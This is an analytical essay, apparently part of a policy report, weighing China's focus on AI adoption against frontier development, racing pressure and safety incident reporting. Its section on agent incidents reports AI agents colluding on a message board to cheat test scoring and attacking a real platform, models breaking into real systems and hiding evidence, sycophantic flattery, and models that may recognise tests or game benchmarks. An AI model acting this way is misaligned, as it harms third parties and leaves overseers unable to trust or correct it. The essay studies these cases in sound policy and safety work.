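Suppose the frontier improves by g = 14 points a year, which is Epoch AI's trend. The other two values are invented for illustration: the follower's original research adds h = 7 points a year, and catching up with the leaders adds k = 0.875 points a year for each point of the gap. The gap then settles at 8 points, or about seven months. If the follower gives up original research and puts everything into applications, h falls to zero and the gap doubles to 16 points, or about 14 months. Once the gap settles, the follower's models still improve by 14 points a year, as fast as the frontier. The follower can concentrate on adoption because the leaders do the research that advances the frontier. If they stopped, it would catch up with them and then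 stop improving too.

The leaders can also make copying harder. With h back at 7, halving k would also double the gap to 16 points. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, demanded that Anthropic suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models at the time. Ahmed says the gap may widen for reasons that include a crackdown on distillation, export controls and the immaturity of Chinese chips.

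### Cheap models and the leaders' income

The equation treats the frontier's speed as fixed, but followers can change it by competing for the leaders' customers. In April 2026, three Chinese open-weight models offered intelligence comparable to the leading closed models at between half and a sixth of the price, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Willison (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That is a quarter of Anthropic's price for Fable 5.2 but no lower than OpenAI's price for GPT-6.1 Sol.

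A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 came second to Fable 5 on a test of office work, but cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

Cheap models have two opposing effects on the leading developers' revenue. They let a clinic or a small manufacturer try AI that it could not otherwise afford, and some of these users may later pay for something better. They also limit what the leaders can charge for all but their best models. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 about 20 per cent below its predecessor. To earn the same revenue, it has to sell about 25 per cent more, which takes more chips unless the model runs more efficiently. Cheaper rivals may have contributed to the price cut, but so may Anthropic's American competitors.

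Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) quotes Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, who thinks American laboratories would not lobby against open-weight models unless they feared them. Mozilla favours open software, so he is not neutral. Revenue figures don't yet support the fear, since Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, when capable open-weight models were already plentiful. Either open-weight models have so far widened demand for AI much more than they have taken customers from American laboratories, or something unrelated, such as better coding agents, has outweighed both effects.

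If cheap models eventually cut the leaders' income, investment in frontier AI would probably slow and the followers would have less to copy. An application-driven country that gives its models away could then unintentionally delay general AI for everyone.

### Does the application-driven country use more AI?

All of this assumes that China really does put AI to work more widely than the United States, and the surveys disagree about that. The software company SAS, the consultancy McKinsey and Microsoft have each published figures for both countries:

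| Source | China | United States | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 83% | 65% | Organisations using generative AI |
| McKinsey | 56% | 57% | Organisations, by their own report |
| Microsoft | 15.4% | 26.3% | People of working age |

SAS counts organisations and Microsoft counts people, which explains much of the gap between their results. A company with a thousand staff counts as a user if one department has a chatbot. Suppose, using invented shares, that a fifth of the staff use AI in each Chinese organisation that has adopted it, and two fifths in each American one. With the SAS rates, about 17 per cent of Chinese staff and 26 per cent of American staff would be users, which is close to Microsoft's result. Many people also use AI outside work, which this example leaves out, but SAS and Microsoft could both be right.

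Managers in a country where the government is urging everyone to adopt AI also have some reason to say yes when asked whether they use it. Microsoft avoids that problem by estimating use from data its own products collect, but it then has to adjust for people its data covers poorly. There are many of them in China, where domestic apps dominate, so its figure for China could easily be too low.

Robots are the best evidence that China is ahead in applying AI. The Next Web, citing the Stanford index, reports that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. Much of that gap reflects the size of Chinese manufacturing, though, and most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and don't need a general model. Other evidence, including China's idle cloud capacity and Lin Junyang's remark about the low use of coding models there, suggests that China is not ahead.

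On this evidence, China leads in automating factories but probably trails in the everyday use of general models. This weakens the claim that China gave up frontier capability in exchange for adoption, because it isn't clear that it has achieved that adoption yet.

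## Does wide use of applied AI teach what is needed to make general AI safe?

China's adoption drive will put AI into many more hospitals, factories and offices, and people there will learn from what goes wrong. How much this helps to make general AI safe depends on what they learn. They may learn how often a system does its task correctly, and how users can come to trust it too much or lose the skill to work without it. Regulators also learn what to require in accident reports, and courts decide whom to hold liable. People may also learn how capable agents behave when they pursue a goal and do things along the way that nobody wanted.

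Narrow systems can teach a good deal about reliability, over-reliance and regulation. They teach very little about agents, because a program that scores mammograms does not choose how to reach a goal. This gap is the most serious one if the main danger of general AI is that people lose control of it.

### What a careful trial can establish

Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10. In early results, the AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

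A screening method can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the researchers also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed in the two years after each woman's screening. Gommers and colleagues give the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026), published in The Lancet. Radiologists with AI found 338 cancers at screening, and 82 more came to light afterwards. The method's sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was therefore

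338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5 per cent.

Without AI, radiologists found 262 and missed 93, a sensitivity of 73.8 per cent. False alarms were no more common with AI.

Cancers between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but that difference could easily be chance, because the data fit anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial's main purpose was to show that AI with one radiologist was not much worse than two radiologists, and it did. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards, so some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause trouble within two years, or ever.

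This screening trial is about as good as evidence on an AI system's reliability gets, but it took almost five years. The first women joined in April 2021 and the full results appeared in January 2026. OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-5 in that time, so a regulator who demanded the same evidence for each general model would always be judging one that people had stopped using. The result also applies only to one program and one way of organising screening. The method carries over better to general models: assigning people at random, choosing the outcome in advance and waiting long enough for misses to appear.

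### What people do with a reliable tool

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 82 to 45 per cent.

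Relying on AI can also weaken a skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed at the same time.

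These lessons should transfer to general AI better than reliability figures, because they are about the people using the AI, who stay the same. Someone who stops checking an AI's reading of a scan may also stop checking the code that an agent writes. But a radiologist can eventually learn whether the AI was right, since a missed cancer is found later, while a manager who approves an agent's work may never find out that it took a harmful shortcut.

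An adoption programme teaches any of this only if somebody measures the results. China's target of 1,000 industrial agents does not require factories to compare their accident rates before and after adopting the agents. The State Council does ask officials to carry out "AI social experiments in depth" and to build national bases for pilot projects. Those could produce evidence like Sweden's if they had comparison groups, which the document does not require.

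### Driverless cars and the duty to report

Driverless cars resemble general agents more than AI that reads mammograms does, because they act on their own among people who never agreed to take part. Since June 2021, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Companies at first had one day to report the most serious crashes, and a 2025 amendment gave them five.

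The agency publishes the reports, so outsiders can count crashes, but the reports omit each fleet's mileage, which researchers have to get from the companies. The data on human drivers are also incomplete. NHTSA estimates that drivers never report roughly a third of injury crashes to the police, so raw police records make human drivers look safer than they are.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of the driverless-car company Waymo, adjusted for this. Over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. By September 2025 the fleet had driven 127 million miles, and Waymo put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at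 about 90 per cent. Waymo has an interest in the result, but others can check the reports behind the crash counts, and the difference is too large for modest errors in the benchmark to explain.

Deaths are harder to compare because they are so rare. If a fleet's death rate is r per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn). To be 95 per cent confident that r is below the human rate, a fleet with no deaths needs to drive

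n = ln 20 / r

miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles. Waymo had driven less than half of that by September 2025, after years of operation. Counting failures therefore works well for common accidents and slowly for rare ones. It is of little use for a catastrophe that must never happen at all.

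Regulators also learned about over-reliance from the reports. In 2024 NHTSA linked Tesla's Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. Its investigators concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road.

Regulators learned most about incident reporting from a bad report by Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. Cruise's first report to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, NHTSA later fined it 1.5 million dollars, and General Motors stopped funding the service at the end of 2024. Regulators of general AI will face the same problem,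 because the developer will usually be the first to describe what its system did. They will need the raw records and a penalty for leaving things out.

### The case for gradual release

OpenAI has long argued that developers should release general models step by step so that society can learn from each one. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. On this view, developers would also find and correct faults in a weaker system before building a stronger one.

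Some of OpenAI's experience supports the view that wide use teaches lessons about safety. Before it released GPT-3, the company worried mainly about disinformation. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes other misuse that was more common than the company had expected, including spam for dubious medical products.

The clearest example dates from April 2025, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT's model. The update did well in automated tests and a small user trial, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. After the release, the model flattered users and encouraged harmful ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within three days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company suggests that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened a safeguard. The release exposed a fault that testing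 had missed, but data from earlier use had probably helped to cause it.

These lessons all came from a general model in public use. An AI model that only inspects welds cannot flatter users or write spam, so OpenAI's argument supports the wide use of general models much more than it supports subsidies for narrow ones. China's plan to have a few general models serve all of manufacturing would supply more of this experience than Korea's 541 separate factory models did.

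Release has costs that the learning may not repay. Users of a faulty model bear the harm while the developer learns, and nobody can withdraw a model once others have downloaded its weights. Release also attracts money. Within two months of launching ChatGPT, OpenAI had a new multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft, and more money for the next model leaves less time to absorb the lessons of the last one. (It also encourages competitors to hurry.)

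A deeper objection is that lessons from weak systems may not hold for strong ones. A weak model that cheats usually does it clumsily, and its developers can train it to stop. A stronger model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over, so the same training would only teach it to hide its cheating. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) partly answers this objection by describing the path to AGI as a series of fairly continuous steps instead of one sudden leap. If the steps are small, each model should resemble the last closely enough for its lessons to help. However, nobody can know in advance that the next step will be small, and progress appears to have sped up in 2026, so the same number of months would now bring a larger change.

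Release to the public is also becoming less gradual, because companies use their strongest systems themselves first. Stix and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot judge the risks of these systems from the ones on sale. They consider small specialised systems much less likely to pose severe risks in internal use, which also means that those systems reveal less about severe risks. Companies sometimes have good reasons to hold a model back. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the delay of Mythos among the company's costly safety measures. Such delays still mean that hospitals and factories learn from older models.

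### Does slow adoption store up a sudden jump?

Some supporters of early release add that delay is dangerous. If AI keeps improving while few people use it, a lot of unused potential builds up, and its effects may then arrive all at once. Altman made a related argument about hardware, that building AGI sooner would probably slow the last stage of progress toward it because fewer spare chips would be available.

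A small model shows when adoption policy would reduce the unused potential, U. Suppose that AI's potential grows by g units a year, and that society puts it to use at a yearly rate k for each unit still unused. Then

dU/dt = g − kU,

and U settles at g/k. With invented values of g = 10 and k = 0.2, it settles at 50 units. A policy that raises k to 0.25 reduces it to 40. But if customers' money also speeds up research, so that g rises to 13, U settles at 52 and the policy has made the problem slightly worse. Adoption policy shrinks the stock only if it speeds up use by a larger proportion than it speeds up progress. A small country's policy will probably pass that test, because it hardly affects the frontier. A policy across the whole world market might not.

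A sudden jump also requires something to release the stock quickly. Electric motors produced no such jump, because every factory still had to rebuild. AI could be different if agents learn to fit themselves into a firm's software, since that would remove one of the main obstacles everywhere at about the same time, though laws, liability and distrust would still slow things down. Adoption also adds to the stock of data centres, because they are needed to serve customers, and these could run many copies of a newly developed, dangerous model from its first day.

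The claim is therefore plausible but unproven, and it concerns how quickly AI affects society. Hospitals that already used AI would be better prepared for a sudden improvement in it, but they would know no more about whether they could trust the improved system.

### When general agents entered outside systems

The most informative failures of 2026 happened in tests of hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents under test coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after testers told them they were in a simulation.

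Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could trick it. AI systems that inspect welds or read mammograms could not have revealed this behaviour, because it required agents that could plan over several days, recruit one another and look for ways around a rule.

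Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar experience when it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute's hacking tests included such access as standard at the time, but no longer do.

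Nine of those 43 British runs, about one in five, included a harmful step beyond the test's scope. Anthropic's own search of roughly 481 million transcripts found only the four known incidents and no others as serious, a rate of less than one in 100 million. The rates differ partly because Anthropic was looking only for cases as serious as those four. But the conditions surely matter as well, since many of the 481 million transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking. Behaviour that is common in particular circumstances can almost vanish in a large average, so billions of uneventful customer requests would be weak evidence about an agent with unusual freedom.

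Wide release can still provide useful, if weak, evidence about misalignment, which is the tendency of an AI to pursue goals or take actions that its developers did not intend. In its March review of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident that the risk was very low if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But the model was general and the public was using it freely, unlike most systems in a factory programme.

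Everyday use inside AI companies has supplied more evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use in their own work. The Decoder writes that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. The agents were doing jobs there, so ordinary use can teach people about goal-seeking behaviour, but only if the agents are capable and the employer keeps detailed records and lets outsiders read them.

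Even good records have to be interpreted honestly. Anthropic wrote to the US Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and gave no evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz reports that the company later retreated from the letter and that Amodei agreed it could have handled the matter better. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. If the first explanation had stood, other developers would have learned little beyond the need to check their network settings.

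### What nobody can yet measure

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways it has not noticed, partly because of its experience with earlier models. The same reasoning supports gradual release. Anthropic acknowledges that this reasoning is weak if a model's abilities and inclinations change suddenly as it grows, which it says might happen. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

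METR staff examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, since it drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

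If today's models pose little risk because their abilities are limited, experience with them is little evidence that their successors will be safe, since developers are working to increase those abilities.

Researchers in the Swedish trial could calculate the sensitivity of screening because doctors eventually diagnosed the cancers it had missed. A model's hidden aims may never come to light in this way, so nobody can count how many the auditors miss. Developers can partly get around this by deliberately training a model to misbehave and testing whether their auditors catch it. Anthropic cites experience with adversarial training of this general sort as part of its argument, but concludes from it only that severe hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". A planted fault may also be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

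Anthropic's search for break-ins gives a rough idea of how much a search can miss. The company's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four incidents now known. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed that set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, so the prospect of an outside reader helped to uncover the incident.

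Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), thinks the field has started talking too soon about verifying companies' safety claims. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to game it. She wants outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and publish it, so that scientists can reach their own conclusions. Companies would learn from it too, since social and legal obstacles make it hard for them to share details with rivals privately.

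Testing incidents have already changed what developers do. Cotra notes that after the 2026 cases, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. The widespread use of narrow AI in factories and clinics has produced no comparable change in how anyone builds frontier models.

### Who has to report what

If lessons about agents come from incidents, they depend on someone reporting them. American states have begun to require this of the largest developers, whereas China's adoption plan leaves the matter open:

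| Measure | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal order on automated driving | Car makers and operators | Crashes | Five days for the most serious |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
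| China's AI Plus opinions | Not specified | Not specified | None |

The maximum fine for a first violation in New York is $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois has gone further on inspection, with a July 2026 law that will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

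The State Council asks for systems of AI monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and for stronger mechanisms to handle problems such as algorithmic bias and "hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact. It does not tell companies or hospitals to report failures. Other Chinese rules fill part of this gap. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, which could bring a break-in by an AI agent to officials' attention. But that duty falls on the network operator, and the agent's developer may know much more about why the break-in happened.

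California's law could also miss the most informative incidents. Its definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless the deception occurred in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. Greenblatt writes that the agents tried to hide evidence of their cheating but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, so lawyers could dispute whether the definition applies.

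The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Jared Kaplan says that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer. Depending on how a developer counts operations, it might not have to report an incident involving one of the world's most capable models. However, California asks large developers for regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, which gives the state some information about the hidden use that worries Stix and colleagues.

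American legislators could borrow one idea from China's State Council, which wants rules that tolerate trial and error when people apply AI. People who fear blame hide mistakes, and American aviation has addressed this since the 1970s by forgiving some mistakes if people report them. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty by sending a confidential report to a NASA-run system within ten days. The State Council's opinions offer officials tolerance without requiring such reports.

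## Does a focus on applications reduce racing pressure?

A company that expects a rival to overtake it may not take the time to learn from an accident and act on it. An application-driven policy might ease this pressure, because thousands of hospitals and factories can profit from AI without being first. But the policy can also turn a country into a fast follower, which gives the leader more reason to hurry.

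### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of racing pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

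A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e stands for enmity, or how much worse losing is than winning. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader only has to worry about the team in second place. Suppose the leader is ahead by d and chooses safety s. To overtake, the laggard must cut its own safety below s − d, so it can expect at most about s − d from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore gives up if

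s − d ≤ s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader can afford safety of d/e, up to the maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the laggard would gain by overtaking it.

With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader can keep its safety at 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. The laggard could win only by cutting its safety to just under 0.1, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.1. Letting the leader win gives it 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so it gains nothing by cutting safety to win.

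Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is random. If capability can vary as much as safety and enmity is at its maximum, two teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, face a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If they know both capabilities, the chance rises to about 67 per cent, because the leader can see when the race is close and cuts its safety in response. With five teams that know all the capabilities, it is about 83 per cent. With two teams that know both capabilities, halving enmity lowers the chance from about 67 to about 42 per cent.

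### What adoption does to the lead and to enmity

A contest over adoption has many winners. If a country's firms can still sell medical or factory AI after a rival builds the best general model, losing costs them less, and e falls. Fast following has the opposite effect on safety because it shrinks d. These invented cases show how the two effects combine:

| Case | Lead d | Enmity e | Safety the leader can afford |
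|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Enmity halves | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Lead and enmity both halve | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Lead halves, enmity falls by a quarter | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 |

A focus on applications therefore reduces racing pressure only if it lowers enmity by a larger proportion than it shrinks the lead. Nobody has measured either change, so the model does not determine the net effect.

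The effect on racing pressure also depends on which developer is second. American developers have built every model at the recent frontier, so an American laboratory's closest rival is usually another American laboratory. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan describes a race among American developers to reach general AI first. A Chinese adoption drive would not change how far apart those companies are. It could still affect them if a cheap Chinese model took their customers, or if Washington used Chinese progress as a reason to lift rules on them.

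### Where the model misleads

The racing model covers a single race with a single prize. Real developers release new AI systems every few months, and a company that loses one round can win the next, which should make each loss less serious. The model would be closer to reality if the first company to automate AI research could extend its lead too quickly for anyone to catch up. Whether applications lower enmity therefore depends partly on whether automation would have that effect, a technical question that adoption policy can't settle.

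The formula for the leader's safety also covers only two teams. The model allows for more, but assumes they all feel the same enmity towards each other. It leaves out governments, which could require a minimum level of safety, and investors, who could withdraw after a scandal.

The assumption that safety work only lowers a team's score matters most for applications, because customers often pay for reliability. Suppose some safety work also improves the product, so each unit of safety lowers the score by only k instead of 1. The same calculation then gives the leader a safety level of d/(ke), where d is its lead and e is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, reducing k from 1 to 0.5 would raise the leader's safety from 0.5 to 1, which is complete safety.

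Hospitals and factories would push k down, since they have reason to avoid a product that misreads scans or stops a production line. But buyers reward only the safety they can observe, such as a low rate of false alarms, and they cannot tell whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Commercial demand may therefore make reliability cheaper without lowering the cost of work on hidden misalignment, and a company short of staff would have a reason to move people from misalignment to reliability.

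Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI, made a similar complaint when he resigned in May 2024. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is one person's account, and OpenAI's leaders responded with reassurances. But Leike had seen the company's decisions from the inside, and the products he blamed for crowding out safety work are applications.

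### Products that set off races

ChatGPT was more a product launch than a scientific advance. OpenAI released it in November 2022, using a model from a series it already sold to developers. Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it to the general public. Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, according to the New York Times, Google's managers declared a "code red". Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, one day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google's advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about 100 billion dollars in market value in a day.

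Google was already training very large models when ChatGPT launched, but the launch clearly changed how soon Google released a chatbot to the public and how much it checked the chatbot first. The launch also showed investors everywhere how many people wanted such a product, which raised the value of winning.

Anthropic, by contrast, wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before any public release, because it was wary of speeding up progress by demonstrating what the model could do. It began to offer Claude after ChatGPT came out, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is the company's own account, and it is a flattering one. Even taken at face value, it shows that one developer's restraint lasted less than a year and did not prevent the race,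 though it may have delayed it by some months.

Releases by followers can have the same effect. After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as quoted by ChinaTalk, argued that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He said that three to five American companies could previously make models at or near the frontier, and that now one Chinese company could too. In the race model's terms, he saw an extra team and a smaller lead, and he asked his government to restore the lead. South Korea likewise decided to expand its frontier programme after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, though in that case the follower was reacting to the leader.

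None of these releases came from an adoption policy, and a subsidy for weld inspection would be unlikely to alarm Google. A policy that paid millions of people to use general assistants might, because it would enlarge the market that Google and its rivals are competing for. So the applications most likely to add to racing pressure are also the ones that bring the most money to general research.

### One word for different goals

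American officials regularly describe AI as a race with China. In the Brookings podcast, host Ryan Hass plays a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States cannot lose the "AI arms race". Hass notes that the Trump administration uses this language to explain its drive to produce more energy and limit regulation of AI companies. Talk of a race can therefore weaken safety rules even if China is pursuing a different goal.

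Chan thinks it is, and calls the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, agrees that the word "race" hides a great deal. But he says that the race mostly serves to justify policies after the fact in the United States, whereas in China a political and economic need to compete is built into the system.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh finds little evidence that China's government is racing towards superintelligence, and he worries that Americans who say it is will bring the race about. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, stresses that the United States and China are competing to build frontier models, to spread AI through their own economies and to persuade other countries to use their technology. One country could lead in one of these areas and trail in another.

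If these writers are right, enmity is lower than the speeches suggest, since a country that mainly wants better factories loses little when a rival's laboratory reaches a milestone first. But a government acts on what it believes about its rival. In the race model, a leader with a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If it wrongly believes that its lead is only 0.2, it chooses 0.25, unnecessarily raising the risk of disaster from 50 to 75 per cent.

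### An adoption plan as a rival's bid

Plans to promote AI adoption are easy to misread as preparation for a race to general AI. A data centre can serve users such as hospitals by day and run experiments by night, as DeepSeek's chips do. Orders for domestic chips, large computing clusters and factory data would look much the same whether a country wanted better factories or was secretly preparing to attempt general AI. An American analyst who assumes the worst will find some support in Chinese plans, which mention general AI. A Chinese analyst could be just as suspicious of the American Genesis Mission, officially a programme to apply AI to science.

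Rivals may also object to an adoption plan that has no hidden aim. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing seeks dominance by getting the world to use cheap models that anyone can download. In 2024 China's foreign ministry announced a programme to share such models, expertise and infrastructure with developing countries. Osaji urges American negotiators to see this as a separate race. Edelman compares this race with 5G, the mobile-network standard, where the United States ended up relying on foreign hardware.

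On this reading, a contest over adoption has few winners. If the country whose models everyone uses can set standards or cut others off, second place is a serious loss and e stays high. Edelman reports that European officials already worry about this with American as well as Chinese suppliers. One country's hospitals can use AI without taking anything from another's, but two companies cannot both supply the underlying model. An adoption policy is more likely to calm a rival if it lets buyers choose foreign models, and China's procurement rules for domestic products do the opposite.

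### Proposals to build tools instead

Some advocates want governments to choose applications instead of general AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, makes this case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He describes dangerous AI as a combination of autonomy, generality and high intelligence. A driverless car is autonomous but narrow, and a program that predicts protein shapes is highly capable at one job. Aguirre would encourage systems like these, which he calls "tool AI", and prevent developers from building ones that are strong in all three.

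Unlike adoption policy, his proposal sets a limit. He wants a legal cap on the computing power used to train and run a model, and much stricter liability for developers whose systems combine the three qualities. In October 2025, the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Subsidizing tools without such a limit would leave frontier laboratories free to continue, and they would earn money whenever a tool ran on one of their models.

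Aguirre answers the worry about China by arguing that if nobody can control the resulting AI, the winner of the race gains nothing, so each country has its own reason to stop. An invented example shows the limits of this argument. Suppose that the present situation is worth 0.5 to each of two equally capable countries, and that even the most careful project would succeed only one time in ten. Success is worth 1 to the country that achieves it but, because enmity is 0.8, only 0.2 to its rival. If its rival holds back, a country that builds gets 0.1 instead of 0.5, so it should hold back too. If its rival builds, it gets 0.02 by holding back and almost 0.1 by finishing first. Each country therefore has reason to hold back only while it expects the other to do the same, and restraint collapses if either begins to suspect that the other's factory plan is a cover for building general AI.

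Critics also doubt that AI tools will stay tools. Gwern Branwen's argument that competition turns them into agents has held up well, since coding agents are among the most profitable AI products of 2026. These agents already combine much of the autonomy, generality and skill that Aguirre wanted to keep apart. Buyers would lose a great deal by giving them up, and general models have often outperformed specialised ones in finance and medicine. Other opponents fear the consequences of slowing down alone. According to Semafor, Amodei wrote in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, while taking care to avoid catastrophe.

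Another objection is that Aguirre's suggested cap on training, 10²⁷ operations, would have stopped few of the models that now worry people, because developers have learned to do more with each chip. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than a tenth of that limit.

A rule based on the purpose of the work is hard to apply to borderline cases. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define the boundary for laws or promises that would limit how much computing power companies use to improve AI. They would exempt narrow safety work and "narrow product development", so that companies could still serve outsiders. They would rather wrongly count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They would consider dropping the exemption for narrow products if judges found the definition too hard to apply.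 Applied work is the natural place to hide general research, so even people who want to protect applied work may end up restricting it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

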